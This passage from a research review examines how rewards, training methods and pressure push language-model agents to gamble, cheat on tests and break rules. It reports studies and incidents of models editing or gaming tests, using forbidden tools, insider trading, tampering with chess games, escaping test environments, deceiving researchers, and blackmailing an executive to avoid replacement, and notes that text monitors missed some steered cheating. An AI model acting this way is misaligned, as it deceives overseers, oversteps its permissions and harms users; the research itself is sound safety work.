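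None of these experiments trained the same agent on both pass-fail and graded rewards and measured how much risk it took as it fell behind. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) comes close. It trained the same agents with both, and the graded reward raised their success rate by 5.2 percentage points more than the pass-fail reward did. A reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the graded reward's advantage on a related measure. But the paper compared how often the agents succeeded, and they could succeed more often by taking either more risk or less.

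The queue of cars would be a simple setting for the missing experiment. A pass-fail driver would earn 1 for reaching the exit, and a graded driver would earn 1/9 for each place gained, with the same penalty for crashing. One place from the exit with one move left, the pass-fail driver should overtake unless the crash penalty exceeds 3, and the graded driver should overtake unless it exceeds 1/3. With no crash penalty, both should overtake, because partial credit for progress does not make crashing any worse.

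## Training that rewards lucky gambles

A pass-fail reward can make a bad gamble the best way to earn reward. Some training methods also teach an agent to gamble even when a safer action would earn more reward on average, because the agent learns mainly from the attempts that turned out well.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always scores 5, or a gamble that scores 10 with probability 0.3 and −10 with probability 0.7. The gamble averages −4. The agent is not behind and has no target to reach, so if it learns to gamble, the training method is the cause.

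### When luck averages out

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO make an action more likely when it scores above a baseline and less likely when it scores below. If the agent starts by choosing each action half the time, its average score is 0.5, which can serve as the baseline.

| Attempt | How often | Score | Score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 50% | 5 | +4.5 |
| Gamble that wins | 15% | 10 | +9.5 |
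| Gamble that loses | 35% | −10 | −10.5 |

A single win pushes the agent towards gambling about twice as strongly as a safe attempt pushes it away. But losses are more than twice as common as wins, so gambles average 4.5 below the baseline, and over many attempts the agent learns to play safe.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) proves that such updates still point in the right direction on average when the baseline is the mean of a small group of attempts. The proof does not cover GRPO's further step of dividing by the group's standard deviation.

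Luck also makes learning noisier. Sakib trained a small language model to handle customer requests with tools that often failed at random. These failures accounted for 33–38% of the variation in reward on a given task at the start of training and 44–53% at the end. In another set-up, the grader marked 10% of correct results as wrong. When all eight attempts in a group were correct, their rewards still differed in 56% of cases, and in those cases the model was learning only from grading errors.

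A training method that is right on average can still fail to find the better action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent's first action leads either to an early reward that depends on a coin flip or to a long wait, after which the right final action earns a guaranteed reward. Waiting is worth twice as much as the coin flip if the agent knows the right final action. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and PPO, a widely used one, both failed to learn this. Methods that cannot connect a late reward to an early action end up relying on the coin flip.

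### Imitating successes

Many developers also train a language model by keeping only its successful attempts and having it imitate them. If success means scoring 10, they keep only winning gambles. The losing gambles are left out of training, so the model learns to gamble every time, for an average score of −4. If success means scoring at least 5, they keep all the safe attempts and the 30% of gambles that win. Starting from an even mix of safe attempts and gambles, the share of gambles falls to 23% after one round of training and 8% after two.

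*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. The result extends to graded scores if the success label is faithful, meaning that an attempt's chance of counting as a success rises linearly with its score. On a scale from −10 to 10, a score of 10 always counts, a score of 5 counts 75% of the time and a score of −10 never counts. Under this labeling, the safe action succeeds 75% of the time and the gamble 30%. One round of imitation cuts the share of gambles from 50% to 29% and raises the average score from 0.5 to 2.4.

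For a single choice like this one, the proportional gain in the success rate equals

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)².

In the example this is (0.225/0.525)², or 0.18, so the success rate rises by 18%, from 52.5% to 62.1%. If all the actions succeed about equally often, imitation changes almost nothing.

A stricter definition of success can help up to a point. Russo simulated 100 actions, of which 99 averaged 0.5 but varied widely and one reliably scored about 0.9. A fairly high success threshold picked out the reliable action better than faithful labels did. An even higher threshold favoured the variable actions, which occasionally scored close to 1, and the average result got worse.

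The danger therefore comes from how the developer defines success. Russo shows that REINFORCE with a pass-fail reward amounts to imitating successful attempts and collecting new attempts after every small update. If only a score of 10 passes, an agent trained with REINFORCE will also learn to gamble. These results come from proofs and a toy simulation, so they do not show how often developers' definitions of success lead language models to gamble.

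### Asking for a high score

Return-conditioned learning keeps every attempt and labels it with its final score, or return. The model learns which action usually goes with each score in a given situation. When the user asks for a high score, the model takes the action it associates with that score. The Decision Transformer is the best-known system of this kind.

In the example, a model asked for a score of 5 plays safe, while a model asked for 10 always gambles, because every attempt that scored 10 was a gamble. More data would not help, since the model has already learned correctly that gambling preceded every score of 10, but it cannot control whether its own gamble succeeds.

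Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) described this problem early on in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their gambling game, one action always scores 1, while another sometimes scores 1 but averages −2.5. A return-conditioned agent asked for a score of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time, however much data it has. In their experiment, the agent's best average was −0.02, whatever score they asked for. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example in *Dichotomy of Control*, where an agent can choose a certain 10 or a 1% chance of 100. When asked for 100, it chooses the gamble, which averages 1.

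Both papers propose removing luck from the label. Paster and colleagues group attempts so that an attempt's group reveals nothing about how chance events turned out, then label each attempt with its group's average score. In the running example, every gamble would be labelled −4, even those that won, so asking for a high score would no longer produce a gamble. Paster and colleagues' agent scored the maximum of 1 in the gambling game. Yang and colleagues replace the score with a learned description of the agent's future behaviour, which they train to leave out events the agent cannot control. Neither paper tested language models.

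### Rewarding the best of several attempts

A computer can often check several answers to a mathematics or programming problem and keep the best, so some developers train models to maximise their best score among k attempts. They also worry that ordinary training can eliminate rare behaviour that earns high rewards, a problem that *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses.

In the example, an agent that gambles four times wins at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The best of its four scores averages about 5.2, slightly more than the 5 it would get by playing safe. An agent that gambles on 61% of its attempts and plays safe on the rest does better still. Its best score averages 7.3, although its average score per attempt is −0.5.

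Whether this is a problem depends on what happens to the other attempts. The user loses little if they are wrong proofs that a checker discards, but if every attempt is a real trade, four gambles lose 16 on average while four safe actions earn 20. The training would also be unsuitable for a model that gets only one attempt once deployed.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call these objectives risk-seeking in *RSPO*. They note that a simple version of the training gives every attempt in a group credit for the best score. If one of four gambles wins, the three that lost get as much credit as the winner. The researchers call this "hitchhiking" and prevent it by crediting each attempt only with what it adds to the best score. This makes training more efficient, but the preference for variance remains because it comes from the objective.

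An agent that makes its attempts one after another and remembers the results can do the opposite of gambling for resurrection. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) describes an agent with two attempts. A safe action scores ½ but occasionally fails, and a risky one scores 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The agent should start with the safe action and gamble only if it succeeds, because it then keeps the ½ even if the gamble fails. If the safe action fails, the agent has no score to fall back on and should try the safe action again.

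When rewards are pass-fail, training for the best of k attempts means maximising pass-at-k, the chance that at least one attempt passes. If each attempt passes with probability p, pass-at-k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This rises with p, so on any one problem the approach most likely to pass once is also the best for k attempts. Pass-at-k therefore adds no reason to gamble on a single problem beyond the one a pass mark already creates.

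Training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts gives more weight to hard problems. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that it multiplies the training signal from each problem by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. When k is 8, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets about 89 times as much weight as one it solves half the time. If the model's occasional successes on the hardest problems come from reckless shortcuts, it would learn more from those shortcuts. This is an inference, because Barakat and colleagues studied mathematics and coding problems, not reckless behaviour.

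Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, measured the effect on two open language models, using mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | One attempt | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Best of 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attempt | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best of 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

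Both models became less reliable on a single attempt. This does not show that they learned to accept bad gambles, since a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is penalized no more than any other failure. Another explanation, from the analysis by Barakat and colleagues, is that learning to solve hard problems can make a model worse at easier ones. Theory predicts that training on the best graded score makes a language model choose actions with a worse average score, but none of these papers measured whether it does.

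### Small groups and rare harms

The gamble in the example usually loses, so an agent can easily learn that it is a bad bet. A different gamble might score 6 with probability 0.9 and −94 with probability 0.1. It also averages −4, but it beats the safe action nine times out of ten.

Suppose GRPO compares one safe attempt with one attempt at this gamble. The gamble usually scores 1 point more than the safe attempt, but occasionally scores 99 points less. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, the rare loss counts no more than each usual win, so training makes the gamble more likely. In a group of eight attempts, half of them gambles, training still pushes towards gambling on average. Without the division, the rare loss would count in full and the agent would learn to play safe.

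This is only a calculation, but it fits the results of Dong and colleagues, whose models caused more harm after training with GRPO.

If the gamble does harm once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain no harm. A method that counts rewards in full can still learn from the few groups that include a harmful attempt. But if the gamble does harm once in 100,000 attempts, the harm would probably never appear in a training run of 19,200 attempts, the length of Sakib's, even if the agent took the risk every time.

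Training can also fail to discourage common harms if the reward leaves them out. Suppose the gamble always scores 10 during the attempt, but in 70% of cases it later causes the user harm that would score −20. It still averages −4 for the user, but the training reward is 10 every time, so even a method that averages its rewards perfectly will learn to gamble.

Small groups can also miss good behaviour. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group changes the model, because it contains both passes and failures, without including a particular rare way of passing. Suppose half of all attempts pass and 5% of all attempts pass by the rare method. This would then happen in 45% of groups of two attempts, 66% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 32. These updates can make the common methods more likely and the rare one less likely. If a lucky shortcut is the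 common way to pass and careful work is the rare one, the careful method could disappear.

Plyusov and colleagues found a related loss of variety in language models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, training with groups of eight instead of two raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. They did not test whether the remaining methods were riskier.

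### Removing luck from the comparison

One way to separate luck from skill is to compare actions under the same luck, which Sakib did by giving every attempt in a group the same schedule of tool failures. Models trained this way completed an average of 66.8% of test tasks, compared with 61.8% for models trained with separate failures for each attempt. However, the comparison used only three pairs of training runs, and the method missed the target for faster learning that Sakib had set in advance. Giving every attempt in a group the same grader errors made little difference to learning.

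Outside a simulator, people usually can't repeat an event with the same luck. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to predict how an observed attempt would have gone if the agent had acted differently and chance events had stayed the same. They tested this on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player must jump over or duck under obstacles that appear at random. Agents trained with these counterfactual predictions hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with ordinary predictions, though the second figure varied widely between training runs. Kim and colleagues did not test language models.

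These methods work best on luck that would have affected the agent whatever it did, such as a general tool failure, and help less when the gamble itself creates the luck. In the running example, the safe action scores 5 whether the gamble would have won or lost, so holding luck fixed removes no noise from the comparison. For groups of four, Kim and colleagues guarantee less noisy learning only if the luck common to all actions is nearly four times as large as the luck that depends on the action. In the example, the two kinds of luck are equal when the agent gambles half the time, so the guarantee does not apply. The agent still has to see enough losing gambles to learn that they usually lose.

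Agents can also learn the wrong thing from luck without further training, by writing lessons for their own later use. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 language models the record of an earlier task done with one of two tools. The better tool had worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. Each model wrote a lesson from the record. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and both tools' full history before choosing a tool.

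When the better tool had failed by chance, new sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for those that read an irrelevant note. The lesson had almost no such effect when the worse tool had succeeded by chance. Bad luck therefore affected the models' choices more than good luck did. Most of the effect appeared when the history did not say whether failures were independent, in which case a recent failure might reasonably suggest a continuing fault.

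The instructions for writing lessons also affected how often the models chose the worse tool. Nakayashiki's standard method was to give the models different instructions after successes and failures, and to ask for ways to recover after failures. Telling the models to judge a decision only by what was known beforehand reduced choices of the worse tool to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the models to write that nothing needed to change, reduced such choices to 3.1%.

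## Language-model agents facing impossible tasks and pressure

If reckless shortcuts sometimes earn reward in training, language-model agents may have learned to take them when careful work fails. Researchers usually test for this by giving an agent a task it can't finish within the rules and counting how often it breaks them.

Such a test shows whether an agent values finishing the task more than obeying the rules, which is different from gambling. Suppose an agent gains 1 from finishing and loses c by breaking a rule. If the permitted method can't work and the forbidden one always does, the agent breaks the rule whenever c is less than 1. A risk-averse agent would do the same, because the result is certain. A test for gambling has to offer options with different variance, as the investment game in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* did, and keep those options the same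 however far behind the agent is.

### Early cases in trading and chess

In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, had GPT-4 play a trader at a struggling company. The manager demanded better results, the model failed to find good trades, and a colleague then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often traded on the tip and then hid its reason from the manager. It did so less often when the researchers removed the pressure. The choice was closer to a gamble than those in most later tests, because the trade exposed the company to punishment if anyone found out.

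In early 2025, Palisade Research had models play chess against an almost unbeatable program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes tampered with the game instead of losing honestly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Because the opponent was so strong, these games don't show what the same models would do from a winning position.

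### When the permitted tool always fails

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *PropensityBench*. A model gets a job in a simulated workplace and two tools that, according to its instructions, achieve the same result. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do. The other tool, which is safe, always returns an error. The model learns that the fault is in the tool's software, so correcting its request won't help.

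The model first has up to 12 turns with only the task. It then receives up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last, and has up to 12 more turns after each one. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which means AI systems copying themselves or acquiring resources. Each scenario is run once for each of six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tests. The pressure can be a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model itself, a chance to gain power, or weak oversight.

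On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tests without pressure and 46.9% by the end. The table shows six of the models. Its last column is calculated by assuming that every stage carried the same risk as the first.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool without pressure | Used it by the end | Expected by the end if the risk never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
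| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | over 99% |

A model fails a test if it uses the forbidden tool at any point, and a full run has 13 stages, so repetition alone can raise its failure rate. With a 4.7% chance at each stage, GPT-4o would use the tool in 1 − 0.953^13, or 47%, of tests, which is almost exactly its actual rate. The last column is an upper limit on the rate that repetition alone could produce, because a model that always used the tool in some scenarios and never in others would show no rise with more stages.

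Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeded this limit, so pressure or repeated failure must have made it more willing to use the forbidden tool. In the runs where it used the tool, it did so after two or three messages on average. For the other 11 models, the increase could come from the pressure, growing evidence that the safe tool would never work, or having more chances. Sending 12 neutral reminders instead would help separate these explanations. Letting the safe tool fail a random number of times, with no messages, would show how much failure matters by itself.

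Sehwag and colleagues also found that more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden actions came immediately after a pressure message, which they interpret as pressure overriding safety. But GPT-4o gave up at about half of the stages, and giving up brought the next message sooner instead of ending the test. A model that had stopped could act again only after a new message, so neutral reminders might have produced similar timing.

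Models broke the rule more often when the researchers replaced the forbidden tool's alarming name with a harmless one. The average rate of rule-breaking by the end of the pressure messages rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, with Claude Sonnet 4 rising from 12.2% to 47.1% and o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%. The tool did the same thing under both names, and the instructions still contained the warning. For these two models, the new name increased rule-breaking far more than the whole sequence of pressure messages had.

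The models understood the rule. In more than 99% of cases, they correctly answered "no" when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. A model's general ability was almost unrelated to how often it broke the rule.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models impossible tasks without any messages about deadlines or lost revenue. It alters the tests for existing programming problems so that no program can both follow the written specification and pass. For example, a test for a function that identifies prime numbers might require it to treat 7 as not prime. In the main experiments, the model had instructions not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty one, so it could pass only by cheating.

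Some altered tests contained one wrong answer, and others contained a contradiction. In realistic repairs to large programs, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with a wrong answer and 54% of those with a contradiction. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the contradictory tasks, and o3 on 49%. On short, self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the tasks with a wrong answer. An honest solution could not pass the tests in any of these cases, so something other than impossibility must explain the differences. The models had tools for the large programs, which gave them more ways to cheat, but had none for the short problems.

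The wording of the prompt mattered even more. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The rate for o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the cheating may have been an attempt to satisfy conflicting instructions. The prompts did not significantly affect how well the models solved the original problems.

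Zhong and colleagues came closer to varying how far behind a model was. They compared allowing one submission with allowing up to ten, with feedback after each failure. Allowing more submissions raised the average cheating rate on the large, contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But they counted only successful cheating, and extra submissions also let a model correct a failed attempt to cheat. Counting every attempt to cheat would show whether the models were more willing to cheat or just succeeding at it more often. An option to stop and ask for human help greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models.

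These models faced no penalty if their cheating failed or if anyone noticed it, and the experiment did not measure how much harm to users they would accept to pass.

Models can also fail honestly when cheating is available. In Kezendirane's *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to match orders with delivery records, a task that was possible but hard for it. It could raise its score by dropping unfinished orders from its report or marking them complete. In 60 attempts, it tried one of these shortcuts 14 times, failed honestly 35 times and succeeded honestly 9 times. Some of the 14 may have been mistakes, because the researcher's labels do not separate deliberate shortcuts from confusion.

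### When safety rules block the task

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) define "agentic pressure" as the tension when an agent cannot both obey its rules and reach its goal. They added strict rules to three existing agent tests, covering travel planning, web browsing and software tool use, and created a medical scenario. In one travel task, a user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the rules forbid flying and the fastest train arrives five hours after that. After checking every route, the agent decides to book a flight as an exception.

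In the same situation without the urgent wording, the agent apologised and explained that no permitted route existed. The agent was equally far behind in both versions and had the same options. This suggests the urgency of the request changed its choice, although a single worked example cannot show how often that happens.

The main results compare easier tasks with tasks that combine strict rules and strong reasons to break them.

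| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure | Justification score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% | 4.6 |

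All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents deliberately trade safety for success, pointing to GPT-4o, which reached more of its goals while breaking more rules. But only GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B reached more goals under high pressure, and Llama's gain was small. A well-explained refusal of an impossible task also counted as reaching the goal, so a higher success rate may include more correct refusals and is not proof that breaking rules helped the models reach their goals.

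Jiang and Tang also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models construct better excuses. The most capable models had the highest justification scores, which measure how strongly a model's written reasoning argues for overriding a rule. However, GPT-4o assigned the scores and gave itself the highest one. Fuller explanations also give the judge more text in which to find such arguments. The two highest-scoring models also followed more rules than the others, even under high pressure.

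A better test of whether reasoning causes violations is to vary how much the same model reasons. Jiang and Tang did something like this by asking two models to check their own plans for violations before acting. Under high pressure, GPT-4o followed 52.9% of the rules with the check and 54.5% without it, while Qwen3-32B followed 33.4% with it and 32.8% without it. Both models' justification scores rose, meaning they made more excuses, but their behavior hardly changed, so the evidence that reasoning causes violations is weak.

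In another experiment, Jiang and Tang hid urgent messages and signs of difficulty from the part of the system that made decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then followed 56% of the rules under high pressure, up from 47%. GPT-4o improved by less than two percentage points.

### A formula for pressure

In a second paper, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, propose a formula for how pressure builds up:

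P = σ((W / r) × M)

W is the work remaining, and r is the resources the agent has left to do it, such as steps. M is at least 1 and rises with the urgency of the request, and σ describes how sensitive a particular model is. The ratio W/r is a useful measure of how far behind the agent is. If it is above 1, the agent needs more steps than it has.

The agent then compares the pressure to finish with a fixed penalty, λ, for breaking a rule. If breaking the rule would reduce the chance of failure from f to g, the agent does better to break it when

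P × (f − g) > λ.

Jiang and colleagues simplify this to P > λ, which is correct only if obeying is certain to fail and breaking the rule is certain to succeed. The fuller version resembles the harm inequality for pass-fail rewards, with pressure raising the value the agent places on success.

They also argue that pressure must grow as resources run down, even if nothing goes wrong, but they overlook the agent's progress. Suppose an agent needs 10 more steps and has 20 left, so W/r is 0.5. After 8 successful steps, it needs 2 more and has 12 left, so W/r falls to about 0.17. By their own formula, pressure rises only if the agent uses up its resources proportionally faster than it completes the work.

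Jiang and colleagues describe the formula as conceptual and not intended for numerical calculation. The experimental figures match those in Jiang and Tang's paper, so they don't independently test the theory. An independent test would have to give agents the same choice at different values of W/r and check whether violations increased.

### Cheating in teams of agents

An agent's decision to cheat can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each an instance of an existing language model. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

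Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated when working alone on a test that honest code could not pass. The experiments then changed what the agents knew.

| What changed | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 6% | 44% |
| One accepted cheat by a teammate in the shared record | 44% | 96% |
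| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest agent, after one teammate had cheated | 76% | 15% |
| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 0% | 14% |

Much of this would make sense for an agent that wanted to pass, because the cheat had been accepted and the six honest attempts had failed. But incentives do not explain all of it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat also cheated. They may have copied the teammate's code because it was the only example that passed the faulty test.

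Of these experiments, the comparison with six failing teammates comes closest to varying how far behind an agent is. The task and the available actions stayed the same, but one group saw more evidence that honest work would fail. The effect was modest, and seeing any teammates' code, failing or not, could also have caused it, since the other group saw an empty record.

Another result from the same study seems to contradict it. In small teams whose instructions included the sentence about acceptance, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. In later rounds, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work. However, Vaid did not assign these records at random. The teams with only honest work were those in which nobody had cheated in the previous round, perhaps because their problems were harder to cheat on.

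The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Although the new problem came with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

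In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always worked honestly. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether anyone had accepted it. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

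The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of cheating in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This might not hold for other Claude models or settings. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Reports on recent models

Developers and governments also find rule-breaking in tests designed to measure something else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find a hidden code by attacking a simulated computer system within the limits of each task's rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined, including Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes tried to go outside those limits. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task. Cheating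 did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable, and AISI thinks that how developers train a model strongly influences cheating.

The most serious case happened on a task that was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model repeatedly tried to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

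This resembles gambling for resurrection more than altering a programming test does, because the model tried something that might fail and might do real harm. But one case cannot show that being stuck caused the behavior, and AISI's models also cheated on other tasks. Comparing how often models cheat on correctly and incorrectly configured versions of the same task would test whether being stuck makes them cheat.

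The models' own accounts are of limited help in judging their motives. When AISI asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Some incidents affected real companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during tests, after the company accidentally connected them to the internet.

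In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected it to handle more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). These reports are evidence of unsafe behaviour, but they don't by themselves show that the model took larger risks because it was facing failure.

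Some newer models have done better in tests. OpenAI reported that, in realistic browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. Anthropic has also reported lower rates of unauthorised access in its recent models.

These improvements are hard to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well only to pass. A recent model may easily recognise a tool that always fails, followed by increasingly desperate messages, as a test. A low rate of rule-breaking could mean that the model follows rules under pressure, or that it did not believe the pressure was real.

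## What changes inside a model as it keeps failing

Counting how often a stuck model breaks rules doesn't explain why it breaks them, and its written reasoning often omits the reason. So some researchers study the numbers a model computes as it works. They have found patterns in these numbers that grow stronger as failures accumulate, and strengthening or weakening those patterns can make the model cheat more or less often.

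### Finding a direction and steering along it

A language model turns each token it reads or writes into long lists of numbers, called activations. To find how a model represents a concept, researchers give it texts that involve the concept and texts that don't. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that stands for the concept.

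Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations average (5, 2) on stories about failure and (3, 2) on stories about success. The difference is (2, 0), so the first number measures failure. A new text with activations of (3, 4) has a failure reading of 3.

Steering means adding or subtracting some of the direction while the model runs. Researchers usually state the strength as a fraction of the activations' overall length, which is 5 for (3, 4). Steering at −0.25 subtracts 1.25 from the first number and leaves (1.75, 4). The model then continues from the altered numbers, with the same prompt. This lets researchers test whether the direction affects cheating, rather than only observe that the reading rises before a model cheats.

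### "Desperate" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that correspond to 171 emotion words. They call these directions emotion vectors. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. To check the vectors, they varied only the dose of a painkiller that a user claimed to have taken. As the dose became life-threatening, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell.

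*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's own summary, describes a task in which the model had to add up lists of numbers faster than a legitimate solution could. The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used it to write fast code that would not work on other lists. The reading fell once this code passed the tests. It also rose in a long coding session when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget.

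*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering a model toward "desperate" raised its rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks from 5% to 70%, while steering it toward "calm" reduced cheating.

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in a blackmail scenario, in which an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the 72% rate to strengthening "desperate" alone. The released version rarely resorts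 to blackmail.

Strong "anger" steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed the leverage it could have used to protect itself. Steering to weaken "nervous" increased blackmail.

The model's text did not always reveal the change. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." as it cheated. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. A monitor that looked for distress in the text would have missed those cases.

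Attempts to repeat the blackmail result in other models have had mixed success. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction could raise or lower the rate of blackmail in Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. In the larger Gemma 4 31B, *Gemotions* found blackmail rates of 82% with added calm, 86% without steering and 89% with added desperation, which are too close together to be good evidence of an effect.

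### A direction for a task going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a representation of failure itself. They had three open models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano, going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the researchers told the models not to use emotional words or say how the task was going. They call the resulting direction "task badness". They tested it with a message giving the number of times a repair had failed and the number of seconds the last test had taken. The task-badness reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten failures, but did not rise with the number of seconds.

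They then compared 48 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B cheated on ImpossibleBench with 48 in which it did not. Task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' length over the ten turns before the model cheated, but rose by only 0.2 percentage points in the other runs. By the end, it had fallen to 0.8% in the runs with cheating but was still 5.6% in those without. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs.

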